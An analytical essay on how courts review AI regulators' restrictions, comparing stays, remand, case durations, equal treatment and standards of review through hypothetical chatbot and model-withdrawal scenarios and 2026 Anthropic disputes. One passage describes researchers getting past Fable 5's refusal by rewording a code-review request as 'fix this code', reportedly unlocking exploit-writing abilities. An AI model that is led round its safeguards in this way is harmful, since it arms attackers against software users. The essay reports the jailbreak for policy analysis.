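If a court refuses a stay, the case does not delay the measure. EU judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable harm unless the loss threatens the company's survival, and US courts often take a similar approach. A small firm whose only product is the health chatbot could meet that test more easily than Google. Judges are more willing to suspend a measure when the regulator seems to have lacked the power to impose it.

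Expediting a case shortens the wait for both sides. The Supreme Court agreed on 18 December 2024 to hear TikTok's challenge to the law that threatened to ban it, and ruled on 17 January 2025, two days before the law took effect. Courts expedite few cases. The D.C. Circuit normally requires proof that delay would cause irreparable harm and that the decision is open to serious challenge, though it can also expedite a case of unusual public interest. The EU's General Court has a fast-track procedure, which it used for Tetra Laval's merger, but the court can make the parties shorten their arguments and often refuses to fast-track a case with a long file. A technical dispute about a model's test results could easily have too long a file to qualify.

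### Remand without vacatur

US courts usually follow the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993) when deciding whether a faulty measure should stay in force while the agency reconsiders it. The Commission had to recover its costs through fees on the organisations it regulated. It exempted universities, partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers, but refused to exempt Allied-Signal, a uranium processor that said it couldn't either. The Commission had not properly explained why it treated them differently.

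The judges considered how serious the fault was, including how likely the Commission was to have made the right choice anyway, and how much disruption cancelling the fees would cause. They thought the Commission could probably justify its decision. If they cancelled the fees, it would have to refund money it might be unable to collect again. They therefore left the fees in place.

Suppose the chatbot's regulator had not answered the maker's argument about blocking questions on doses, but the logs suggested that users could get round the block. A judge could reasonably keep the chatbot off the market while the regulator wrote the missing explanation. The case for cancelling the withdrawal would be much stronger if the regulator had no power over chatbots, because no explanation could fix that.

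Under remand without vacatur, a company can prove that a regulator broke the law and still remain under the same restriction, while the regulator has little reason to hurry. Some judges also object that the APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful decisions. The EPA's cement rule stayed in force for the ten years the agency took to repair it. But the EPA was also slow when courts cancelled its other air rules. Wagner notes that one D.C. Circuit judge, Raymond Randolph, preferred stays with a time limit, so that the measure lapses if the agency misses its deadline. For an AI product, the limit might be 30 or 60 days. EU judges can keep an annulled measure in effect for a time, and since 2022 judges in England and Wales have been able to delay a quashing order.

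### How long cases take

The table compares the 2026 AI measures and cases with older technical disputes.

| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | Ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | Formal notice, 4 March 2026 | 8 days |
| Export restriction on Anthropic's models | Order, 12 June 2026 | Withdrawal, 30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| Anthropic's California case | Lawsuit, 9 March 2026 | Injunction, 26 March 2026 | 17 days |
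| Same case | Lawsuit, 9 March 2026 | Final judgment, 27 August 2026 | 5½ months |
| Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case | Lawsuit, 9 March 2026 | Ruling, 25 September 2026 | 6½ months |
| US asbestos ban | Rule, July 1989 | Appeal ruling, October 1991 | 2¼ years |
| US cooker standards | Rule, February 2024 | Appeal ruling, August 2026 | 2½ years |
| EU ban on virginiamycin | Regulation, December 1998 | Judgment, September 2002 | 3¾ years |
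| Tetra Laval merger | Prohibition, October 2001 | Final appeal, February 2005 | 3⅓ years |
| EU titanium dioxide warning | Classification, October 2019 | Final appeal, August 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| EU fine on Google over Android | Decision, July 2018 | Final appeal, July 2026 | 8 years |

The table shows that judges can give a provisional ruling within weeks but need months for a full one, even when they hurry. The comparison is rough because three of the EU cases went through two levels of court, Anthropic's cases may still continue on appeal, and the table leaves out measures that nobody challenged.

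AI companies replace their leading models in about the time a quick case takes. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June, with others in between. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that it had reached GPT-5.6 by the following June. If Anthropic had sued over the June order and the case had taken as long as the one in the D.C. Circuit, the ruling would have come on 29 December. The eight-year Android case would span perhaps twenty generations of models.

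Products built on these models may outlast them. The health chatbot's maker can replace the underlying model and keep the same name, users and filter, so a ruling on the chatbot's withdrawal could still decide whether it returns.

### What is a late ruling worth?

A company that wins its case after its model is obsolete gains little from the ruling. The APA does not provide damages, so a US company usually can't recover the sales it lost. The EU allows compensation, but only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Schneider Electric sought compensation after judges annulled the Commission's decision to block its merger with Legrand. It won substantial damages in 2007, but the Court of Justice set aside most of the award in 2009.

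A ruling can be worth more to others than to the parties, depending on what it decides. If a judge holds that letting foreigners use a model over the internet is not an "export", that applies to every later model. But a ruling that one attack on Fable 5's safeguards was too narrow to justify a restriction loses most of its value when Anthropic changes the safeguards. Courts would therefore help most by deciding disputes about a regulator's powers early, even if reviewing the evidence about a particular model takes longer.

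Regulators don't always learn from such rulings. In 2007, Wagner recounts, the D.C. Circuit complained that the EPA was defending one of its air rules with "precisely the position" the court had rejected in an earlier case.

A regulator can word an order so that a court's ruling on it stays useful for longer. If the order withdraws version 3 of the chatbot, the maker can release version 4 and the case becomes pointless. If it instead forbids the maker to offer any version that recommends doses above a stated limit in more than one of 10,000 test conversations, it also covers version 4, and a court can decide whether that limit is justified. The regulator would then need evidence that the limit makes sense for versions it has not tested, so it would have to do some of the work that writing a rule requires.

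## Does court review make intervention more consistent?

Supporters of court review often accept that it takes time, but argue that it makes regulators more consistent. Consistency can mean that a regulator treats two companies alike when their products are equally dangerous. It can also mean that the regulator keeps to its policy from one year to the next, or at least explains a change. Judges can correct either kind of inconsistency, but only if somebody sues. Courts can be inconsistent too, because a company's chances of winning may depend on which judges hear its case.

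### Two hospitals that lost laptops

In 2012 a thief stole a laptop from a faculty member at M.D. Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas. The laptop had no encryption or password and held the health information of 29,021 people. In 2012 and 2013 a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost an unencrypted USB drive, together holding data on about 5,600 more people. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital $4,348,000. HHS had not fined another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, for losing an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients in a burglary.

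When HHS fined M.D. Anderson, the cancer center pointed out that HHS had not fined others for similar violations. HHS's administrative law judge replied that he did not "evaluate penalties based on a comparative standard". The Fifth Circuit cancelled the fine in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). It held that an agency must "treat like cases alike", and that HHS couldn't avoid the comparison by saying that every case has its own facts. The court warned that otherwise an agency could let off its friends, punish its enemies and claim that nobody could check because each case was unique.

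This seems to contradict *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co., Inc.* (1973), in which the US Supreme Court restored a stockyard's suspension even though the appeals court had found it harsher than the Department of Agriculture's usual practice.

The two rulings are compatible. A company can't defeat a sanction merely by showing that others received a milder one (*Glover*), but an agency has to explain the difference if the company produces a close comparison (*M.D. Anderson*). The Department of Agriculture had given a reason for suspending Glover, which had ignored earlier warnings, whereas HHS refused to compare the two hospitals at all. If HHS had argued that M.D. Anderson lost three devices and Cedars-Sinai only one, the judges might have accepted the different treatment.

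*M.D. Anderson* is a weaker precedent than its language suggests. Unequal treatment was one of four separate grounds for cancelling the fine, so the hospital would have won without mentioning Cedars-Sinai. HHS had also misread its own rules on encryption and on disclosing data, and had applied a yearly limit of $1.5 million where Congress had set $100,000. It had already conceded that it couldn't defend more than $450,000. The judges did not discuss *Glover*. But they relied partly on earlier D.C. Circuit rulings that also require agencies to explain differences in treatment, so the principle does not depend on this case.

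Suppose the regulator withdrew the health chatbot over six dangerous answers in 200 conversations but let a rival with seven stay on sale. It could defend the difference by pointing out that the rival had installed a filter within a day or had only a few hundred users, but saying that it judges each chatbot separately would not be enough.

To challenge unequal treatment in court, an AI maker would first have to learn how the regulator treated its rival. HHS must publish a list of health-data breaches that affect 500 or more people, which makes comparisons between hospitals fairly easy. If a regulator closes most AI investigations with a private phone call, companies have little to compare. A public list of incidents and the regulator's response to each would probably do more for equal treatment than a stricter standard of review.

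### Equal treatment and penalty guidelines in Europe

The EU's general principle of equal treatment bars an authority from treating comparable situations differently without an objective reason. Companies often rely on it when they challenge competition fines. One obstacle is that a company cannot claim the benefit of someone else's unlawful treatment, so it has no right to be let off because the Commission wrongly let off a rival.

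Another obstacle is that the Commission is allowed to become stricter. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), heating-pipe makers that had formed a cartel objected that the Commission had calculated their fines with a method it published only after the cartel ended. The Court of Justice held that companies cannot count on fines staying at their earlier level. But it also held that if the Commission departs from its published guidelines in a particular case, it must give reasons that are compatible with equal treatment.

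Guidelines give a court something to compare the decision with. For competition fines, the European Commission starts with up to 30% of a company's yearly sales in the affected market, multiplies that by the number of years the breach lasted, and then adjusts the result. The European Data Protection Board adopted a method for calculating privacy fines in 2023, so that national authorities would start from similar figures.

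Guidelines for restrictions and recalls are harder to write than guidelines for fines. A formula can set a fine from a company's sales and the number of years the violation lasted, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether six dangerous answers call for a withdrawal or a filter. A regulator could still publish rough thresholds, for example that it will normally accept a filter if the maker shows that fewer than one answer in 10,000 remains dangerous. A company that met this threshold and still had its product withdrawn would have a much better case than one that could only point to a rival that was treated more leniently.

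UK judges give companies less help. In 2010 the competition authority fined several companies over tobacco prices. Gallaher, a cigarette maker, had settled for about £50 million. A retailer, TM Retail, had also settled, but only after officials assured it that it would benefit if other companies won their appeals. Others did win, and the authority refunded TM Retail but not Gallaher. In *R (Gallaher) v CMA* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled against Gallaher. It held that equal treatment is not a separate ground of judicial review in domestic law, and that the question was whether the authority had acted rationally. The authority had made a mistake in giving TM Retail the assurance, and it did not have to repeat that mistake for other companies.

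### One AI developer restricted, its rivals left alone

Anthropic made a complaint of this kind in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as comparably capable. No public report describes a similar order against OpenAI or any other rival. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, reported that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts.

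The Commerce Department's most convincing justification for the difference would have been that Anthropic's model was more dangerous once its safeguards failed. Mayer Brown (2026) writes that, according to public reports, the method for bypassing the safeguards gave access to unrestricted cybersecurity abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. If GPT-5.5 was worse at these tasks, the two models were not like cases.

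Officials also blamed Anthropic's behavior. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had damaged trust. A company's reaction can justify a harsher measure if, as in *Glover*, the company has ignored warnings and so is likely to leave the danger in place. But the warnings in *Glover* were on record, whereas Anthropic and the government disagree about what officials told the company before the order. Merely annoying officials would not make Anthropic's model more dangerous than OpenAI's.

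Another possible justification is that OpenAI cooperated. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, report that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, GPT-5.6. But that is a later model than the one Anthropic had named, and the agreement became public two weeks after the order, so it can't easily explain why officials left GPT-5.5 alone on 12 June.

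The department could also have said that it had to start somewhere. Courts generally let agencies deal with a problem in stages, and a regulator that has received a detailed report about one model can reasonably act on that report first. This reason weakens the longer the regulator leaves comparable models alone.

Because the export statute is exempt from the APA, no judge was likely to ask the department for any of these reasons. Even if a judge could have reviewed the order, that might not have helped Anthropic much, since the department could have ended the unequal treatment by restricting GPT-5.5 too. If both models were dangerous, restricting both might have been the right outcome for public safety.

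### Changing course

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) sets the rule for how US agencies may change their policies. The FCC had long tolerated an isolated swear word on television, but in 2004 it decided that one could be enough to break its indecency rules. It then found that Fox had broken them in 2002 and 2003, when Cher and Nicole Richie swore at award shows. Five justices held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain the change more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

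Fox eventually won in 2012, when the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against it because the agency had not given broadcasters fair notice of its stricter policy before the shows aired. An AI regulator could therefore tighten its approach to chatbots fairly easily for the future, but it would risk having a court overturn any penalty for answers given while its old policy allowed them.

In a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court narrowed companies' protection against changes in regulators' requirements. More than 500 companies applied to the FDA to sell 6.5 million products, and it rejected essentially all the applications for flavoured ones, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Manufacturers complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. They said, for example, that it had told them they would not need long, expensive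 studies, then rejected their applications because they had no such studies. The Fifth Circuit had agreed with the manufacturers and called the change a "surprise switcheroo".

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the justices unanimously set that ruling aside. Hall explains in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C* that a court asks whether the agency changed its position and, if so, whether it showed awareness of the change and gave good reasons for it. On three of the manufacturers' four complaints, the FDA had never taken a firm position, because its guidance, meetings and speeches were too heavily qualified. Gibson Dunn quotes the justices as saying that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

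The FDA admitted that it had changed its position on the fourth complaint. It had told manufacturers it would consider their marketing plans, which included steps to limit the risks of their products, but then ignored the plans. It argued the mistake was harmless because no plan could have saved the applications. The Fifth Circuit had thought a court must send a case back to the agency unless the law required the same result. The justices found this test too strict, but left the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the manufacturers had shown enough harm.

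The FDA was regulating a new kind of product and working out its requirements in public, much as an AI regulator would. If every draft and every answer at a conference bound the agency, officials would stop explaining their thinking. But *Wages and White Lion* also gives regulators a reason to stay vague, because a regulator that never commits itself can't be shown to have changed its position. A chatbot maker who wants protection should therefore ask for a specific written answer, such as whether the regulator accepts filters for questions about doses, and should not assume its filters are acceptable because rivals with similar ones are still on sale.

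The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Anthropic's models on June 26, 2026, and withdrew them on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Lutnick explained the first change only briefly. According to Tech Policy Press, he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He could probably have satisfied *Fox* with a few more sentences about those safeguards. But even if the APA had applied, Anthropic had no reason to challenge the removal of restrictions on its own models.

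### The order that the FTC cancelled itself

In December 2025 the FTC reversed its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, without any court taking part. One of the tool's functions drafted customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews whether or not they were accurate. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC ordered it to stop offering any service for writing reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson.

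President Trump then made Ferguson chairman, and in July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its past orders and seek to cancel or change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside by two votes to none, the first time it had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners concluded that the 2024 complaint did not describe a breach of the law. The FTC had not alleged in it that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one. The commissioners repeated Ferguson's 2024 argument that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and any other tool that someone might use to write a false advertisement would also be breaking the law.

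The comparison with pencils is not entirely fair, because Rytr had a function specifically for reviews, and the FTC alleged that it produced detailed, genuine-sounding ones with little effort from the user. But the FTC had banned an entire service without showing that it had hurt anybody, and an honest customer could use it for a first draft. A judge could reasonably have decided for either side.

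The reversal would probably satisfy *Fox*. The commissioners said openly that they were changing position and gave legal reasons for it. They cited no new facts about Rytr. The main changes since 2024 were in the FTC's membership and White House policy, but Justice Rehnquist accepted in the airbag case that an election is a reasonable basis for reassessing a rule.

No judge considered the FTC's order against Rytr or its cancellation. Rytr had agreed to the order, and it later agreed to the cancellation and waived the 30-day procedure that the FTC normally has to follow. A shopper misled by a fake review would have struggled to show that the cancellation had caused the harm. In the airbag case, insurance companies had a large financial interest in the rule and sued to save it. An order against one company rarely has such defenders, so an agency can usually drop it without a legal challenge.

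Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) quotes Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official, saying that the agency rarely reopens an order unless the company asks. Sam Levine, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, predicted a "free-for-all for the most connected companies". One reversal does not prove him right. The FTC's stated reasons would apply to any general-purpose tool, and Hancock (2026), in *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*, notes that the agency sent ten companies warning letters about fake reviews on the same day as the reversal. But if a later commission did favour its friends by cancelling the orders against them, the courts would be poorly placed to stop it.

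### Do judges agree with each other?

Judges can hold agencies to a consistent standard only if they apply one themselves. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Miles and Sunstein tested whether judges do this by comparing the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees. They used federal appeals court rulings on decisions of the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. The sample was 653 cases from 1996 to 2006, according to *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles 2009). Miles and Sunstein counted an agency decision as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or public interest group did. The table shows how often judges voted to uphold each kind.

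| | Liberal decisions | Conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic appointees | 72% | 55% |
| Republican appointees | 58% | 72% |

Both groups upheld most decisions of either kind, so politics did not determine the results. But the gaps are large for a test meant to examine an agency's reasoning and not its policy. They were much larger when all three judges were appointees of the same party. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones, and panels of three Republican appointees upheld liberal decisions 29 points less often. On mixed panels the differences mostly disappeared, perhaps because a judge who disagrees can point out weaknesses that the others would overlook.

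The method is crude because who sued is only a rough guide to a decision's politics, although Sunstein and Miles read every case and corrected the obvious mistakes. Companies brought 94% of the labour cases, so the figures for conservative decisions come mostly from EPA cases. If agencies made more mistakes in one political direction, one group of judges might also have been right more often, but Sunstein and Miles thought this could not explain most of the gap.

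Their coding might also be a poor fit for AI cases. It would count the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude as liberal because a company challenged it, even though a Republican administration imposed it. In AI cases, it may matter more which president's officials acted. In related cases about agencies' readings of statutes, Sunstein and Miles found that both Democratic and Republican appointees upheld decisions nine percentage points more often under a president of the party that had appointed them.

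Recent figures show a wider gap. ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* describes a New York Times analysis of votes in 2025, in which appeals judges appointed by Trump supported his administration 133 times and opposed it 12 times. According to a summary on Particle News, a news aggregator, they sided with the administration in 92% of their votes, compared with 68% for other Republican appointees and 27% for Democratic ones. The cases concerned Trump's wider agenda, and many of the votes were on whether a policy could take effect during a lawsuit, so the figures may be a poor guide to how judges review chemical or chatbot tests. A former Arizona solicitor general argued that the votes reflect the merits of the cases. On labour cases, which the 2008 study covered, Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests*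 reports former agency lawyers' view that the courts have become more politicised in recent years.

The Claude rulings only partly fit this pattern. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, is a Biden appointee, and Katsas and Rao, who ruled for the Pentagon, are Trump appointees. But Henderson, who dissented, is a Republican appointee too, and much of the disagreement came from the wording of two different statutes.

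Miles and Sunstein suggested that courts might reduce the role of politics by softening hard look review. Strauss replied in the same issue of the law review that the problem was inevitable, and that hard look review might be only the setting in which it appeared, not its cause. Later work gives each side some support. In 2018 the law scholars Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker reported that partisan differences shrank considerably when appeals judges had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* has since abolished that duty, which may make the judges' politics matter more.

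Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, is more doubtful that the legal test changes much. The study used language models to help classify the outcomes of about 500,000 published federal rulings since 1875, and found no consistent link between the deference rule in force and how often agencies won. Stiglitz suggests that judges with too many cases defer in routine disputes whatever the rule is, and can get around any rule in the few disputes they care about. But agencies may take more legal risks when judges are lenient, which would keep their success rate steady even if the rule mattered. A steady success rate could also hide large differences between judges.

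Nobody can run the same test on the EU courts, because they don't publish individual votes or dissents. Their rulings look unanimous even when the judges disagreed.

### One court for every challenge?

A legislature could reduce conflicts between courts by sending every challenge to a single one. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear cases under one supply-chain statute, and that court also reviews national air pollution rules. The EU sends companies' challenges to Commission decisions to the General Court. With a single court, a regulator doesn't face contradictory orders, and a company can't search for friendly judges. By contrast, a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. The judges of a single court also gain experience of the subject.

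Federal courts sometimes use a lottery to pick a single court to hear all the challenges to an order. In November 2021 OSHA ordered large employers to require Covid vaccination or regular testing, and opponents sued across the country. The Fifth Circuit suspended the order, a lottery sent all the cases to the Sixth Circuit, and the Sixth Circuit lifted the suspension in December. The Supreme Court suspended the order again in January. A lottery prevents conflicting final judgments, but it leaves the choice of judges to chance.

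If only one court hears a type of case, nobody can compare its answers with another court's. Other appeals courts had disagreed with the Fifth Circuit about e-cigarettes, and the Supreme Court took the case because of that conflict and corrected the Fifth Circuit's mistake. If every manufacturer had been required to sue there, the mistake might have remained the law for much longer.

A court's leanings would also affect every regulator it supervises. In *Libertarian Administrative Law*, Sunstein and Vermeule accused several D.C. Circuit judges of inventing doctrines to protect private business from regulation. *Our Illiberal Administrative Law* describes a reply by a University of Virginia professor, who disputed the charge for nearly all the administrative rulings Sunstein and Vermeule had discussed. Whoever was right, the D.C. Circuit hears most challenges to federal agencies, so a bias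 there would matter more than the same bias in another court.

Sending cases to one court also doesn't determine which judges hear them. The D.C. Circuit assigns panels at random, so Anthropic might have drawn two judges who agreed with Henderson. Sunstein and Miles thought requiring mixed panels would reduce political voting more than any other reform they considered, though it would be hard to administer.

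For AI, a single court would be most useful for deciding what powers a regulator has, because companies and regulators need one answer. Disputes over whether a filter works depend on evidence about one product, so two courts can reach different results without contradicting each other. If several courts heard those disputes, people would also notice sooner if one of them kept misjudging technical evidence.

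## Which standard should courts apply to AI regulators?

No US statute yet gives a regulator general power over dangerous AI models, so Congress can still decide how closely courts should review such a regulator's decisions. Scholars and judges have defended several standards. Most defenders of one borrow from the others, but the standards lead to different results when courts apply them to the same decision.

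### One flaw and three measures

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose model to two million users. Every day the model receives 1,000 requests for help breaking into computer networks. It refuses nearly all of them but gives a useful answer to five. The company needs 21 days to fix the flaw. A US regulator can choose among three measures for that period, and its statute does not specify how to choose.

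| Measure | Dangerous answers in 21 days | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 105 | None |
| Access for verified users only | 21 | People who can't or won't prove who they are lose access |
| Withdrawal | 0 | All two million lose access |

The regulator withdraws the model, and the company sues, arguing that verified access would have been enough. Withdrawal stops 21 answers that verified access would have let through. That works out to about 95,000 people losing the model for three weeks per extra answer stopped.

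### Minimal review

In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should ask agencies for very little justification. They point out that agencies are always short of time, staff and information, so it can be rational for an agency to stop researching before it knows the answer, or even to choose arbitrarily between options it can't rank. A judge who demands a complete justification is asking for something a sensible agency would not have produced.

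Gersen and Vermeule also argue that the Supreme Court already reviews agencies this way. By their count, agencies had won 92% of the arbitrariness challenges that the Court decided on the merits since 1982, which makes the nuclear waste case, *Baltimore Gas*, more typical than the airbag case, *State Farm*. In 1986 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had complained that courts deferred to agencies on the meaning of statutes, which judges understand well, but closely examined policy, which they understand less well. The Court has since ended that deference on statutes in *Loper Bright*.

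The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Supreme Court hears only a handful of these cases a year and chooses them itself. Miles and Sunstein's study found that appeals judges voted for agencies much less often. A more serious objection is that an agency can plead lack of time for a spiteful decision as easily as for an honest one. The Pentagon's memo about Claude contained a reason, and a judge who required only a reason might never have reached the emails and declarations that undermined it.

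Under minimal review, the regulator in the invented case would have to show that it had the power to withdraw the model and had really tested it. It could justify withdrawal in two sentences, saying that the model gives criminals five useful answers a day and that only withdrawal stops them all. The court would uphold that decision, but it would also uphold verified access or a warning that let all 105 answers through. The company's argument about a milder measure would therefore hardly matter.

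### Special deference on science

Supporters of the special deference in *Baltimore Gas* argue that a judge can't repeat the agency's tests, and that when qualified experts disagree, the agency must be allowed to choose between them.

Emily Hammond Meazell's *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science* (2011) argues that extra deference on scientific questions gives agencies a reason to present their policy choices as science, a habit Wendy Wagner called the "science charade" in 1995. Meazell thinks judges should work through the technical material and explain it in their opinions, which also lets the public follow it. The strongest objection is that judges make mistakes when they do this. The Court of Justice found that the General Court went too far into the science of titanium dioxide, though it reached the right result.

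The June export controls on Anthropic's models show how easily science and policy mix. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added more flaws, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, who concluded that the export controls harmed US cybersecurity because defenders repair code every day. How the model responded to the second request is a technical question, but whether its help to attackers outweighed its help to defenders is partly a policy question. An official could hide the policy judgment by calling the whole decision a technical assessment.

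Our regulator could also present a non-technical decision as a technical one. The 0.5% rate and the forecast that verification stops four answers in five are technical findings, and a deferential judge would accept them. The decision to cut off two million people to stop 21 answers isn't technical, but if the regulator wrote that "any remaining risk is technically unacceptable" and the judge deferred to that too, the withdrawal would stand.

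A judge who agreed with Meazell would make the regulator write down what it measured and how reliable the measurements were, and separately say openly that it considered 21 answers worse than three weeks without the model. The judge would review that second statement like any other policy choice.

### Hard look

*In Defense of the Hard Look* (1984), by the law professor Cass Sunstein, argued that making agencies explain themselves helps stop them from serving whichever interest group is most powerful. Matthew Stephenson, another law professor, argued in 2006 that an agency will spend weeks on a careful explanation only if it thinks the measure is worth the trouble. Even a judge who can't follow the science can therefore treat a thorough explanation as evidence that the agency considers the measure worthwhile.

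Stephenson's argument is weaker now that a language model can produce a long, orderly explanation in minutes. A judge can still learn something from work that is hard to fake, such as test logs and a reply to the company's best argument.

Sunstein later had doubts about hard look review because of the political voting that he and Miles found.

Whether a court upheld the withdrawal of our model would depend on how the regulator dealt with verified access, which the company had proposed and the regulator's own estimates supported. If the decision did not discuss that option, the court would send it back. The regulator might avoid this by writing, for example, "Verification would cut dangerous answers from five a day to one. We rejected it because criminals can buy stolen accounts, and one working attack could shut down a hospital." It would need some evidence about stolen accounts in its file.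 It couldn't call verification useless, because it had itself estimated an 80% reduction in dangerous answers.

The judge would not ask whether the regulator had correctly weighed 21 answers against two million users. The judge would therefore uphold the same withdrawal if that passage were included and strike it down if it were not.

### Proportionality

Paul Craig, a law professor at Oxford, has argued that UK courts should use proportionality in all judicial review, including cases that don't involve human rights or EU law. He thinks it makes regulators and judges more precise, because the regulator has to name its aim, its alternatives and the costs. A judge can leave all of these vague when calling a decision unreasonable.

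The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to go that far in *Brind* (1991), a case about a government ban on broadcasting the voices of people who spoke for groups such as the IRA. Lord Lowry objected that judges generally lack the training and knowledge to make such choices, and that more people would sue. In *Keyu* (2015), a case about British soldiers' killing of villagers in Malaya in 1948, the Supreme Court left the question for a larger panel of judges.

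Proportionality would force our regulator to answer two hard questions, one of which is what it aims to achieve. If it wants no dangerous answers at all, withdrawal is the mildest measure that will work, because verified access can't achieve that. If it wants to reduce them to one a day, verified access is enough and withdrawal is unlawful. A regulator that aims for zero can therefore pass this part of the test almost automatically.

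The other question is whether the harm avoided justifies the cost. Suppose that losing the model for three weeks costs the average user $10, or $20 million in all. Leaving aside the cost of verification, withdrawal is then worthwhile only if the 21 extra answers would cause an average of more than about $950,000 of harm each. If one answer in 100 led to an attack that did $100 million of damage, the average harm would be $1 million and withdrawal would be narrowly justified. If only one answer in 1,000 did, the average harm would be $100,000 and withdrawal would be far from justified.

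Proportionality would require the regulator to write down and defend its estimate of how many answers lead to attacks. This is the test's best feature, because the whole dispute depends on that number and the other tests would let the regulator leave it out. But nobody knows the number, and a judge who rejects the regulator's guess can replace it only with the company's. EU judges avoid this problem by asking whether a technical measure is manifestly inappropriate. Under that version of the test, the withdrawal would probably stand.

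### Scrutiny that rises with severity and duration

A judge could also apply a stricter test to harsher or longer measures. Courts already do this in part. In *Steadman*, US appeals judges required more explanation for a lifetime ban. In *Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court held that an official's reasons must reflect the stakes for the person affected.

The argument for including duration is that a regulator has less excuse for acting on little evidence as time passes. On the first day it may know only that somebody has broken the safeguards. After two weeks it could have run its own tests, heard from the company and compared alternatives.

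One objection to reviewing harsher measures more strictly is that regulators need harsh measures for the worst dangers, so judges would be strictest when delay could do the most harm. Courts could reduce this problem by starting with light scrutiny and increasing it the longer a measure lasts, so that the regulator can act immediately. To stop regulators from avoiding the stricter test by issuing a series of short orders, a court or legislature would have to count each renewal as part of the original measure.

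Our regulator could withdraw the model for the first few days on a short written statement of what its testers found. To keep it off sale for the full 21 days, the regulator would have to show with evidence that verified access would still leave a serious danger. If it couldn't, it would have to switch to verified access. Compared with a full withdrawal, switching after three days would expose the public to 18 dangerous answers instead of none, but users would lose the model for three days instead of 21.

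Even those first three days of withdrawal look doubtful when the figures are already known, because they would prevent only three more answers than verified access would. A short withdrawal makes more sense if the regulator needs the time to gather information.

### When the flaw rate is uncertain by a factor of ten

Now suppose the regulator knows only that the model answers between 0.05% and 5% of the dangerous requests. Over the 21 days the company still needs for its fix, a warning would let through about 10 to 1,050 answers, and verified access about 2 to 210.

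Uncertainty about the true rate strengthens the case for a harsh measure, because underestimating the rate would do more harm than overestimating it. If the true rate is ten times lower than 0.5%, verified access lets through 19 fewer answers than expected. If it is ten times higher, verified access lets through 189 more. If the rate is equally likely to be above or below 0.5%, and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale within each part of the range, it averages about 1.1%, and verified access would let through about 45 answers on average instead of 21.

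| Standard | Withdrawal if the rate is 0.5% | Withdrawal if the rate is 0.05% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal review | Stands | Stands, and the regulator can say that it had no time to learn more |
| Special deference on science | Stands, unless the judge reviews the policy choice separately | Stands more easily, if the regulator disclosed the range |
| Hard look | Stands if the decision answers the argument for verified access | The regulator must also explain why it didn't narrow the range first |
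| Proportionality | Each answer must cause about $950,000 of harm | The threshold is anywhere from $95,000 to $9.5 million |
| Scrutiny that rises with severity and duration | The first days stand, and the rest needs proof | The first days stand more easily, and the rest depends on new tests |

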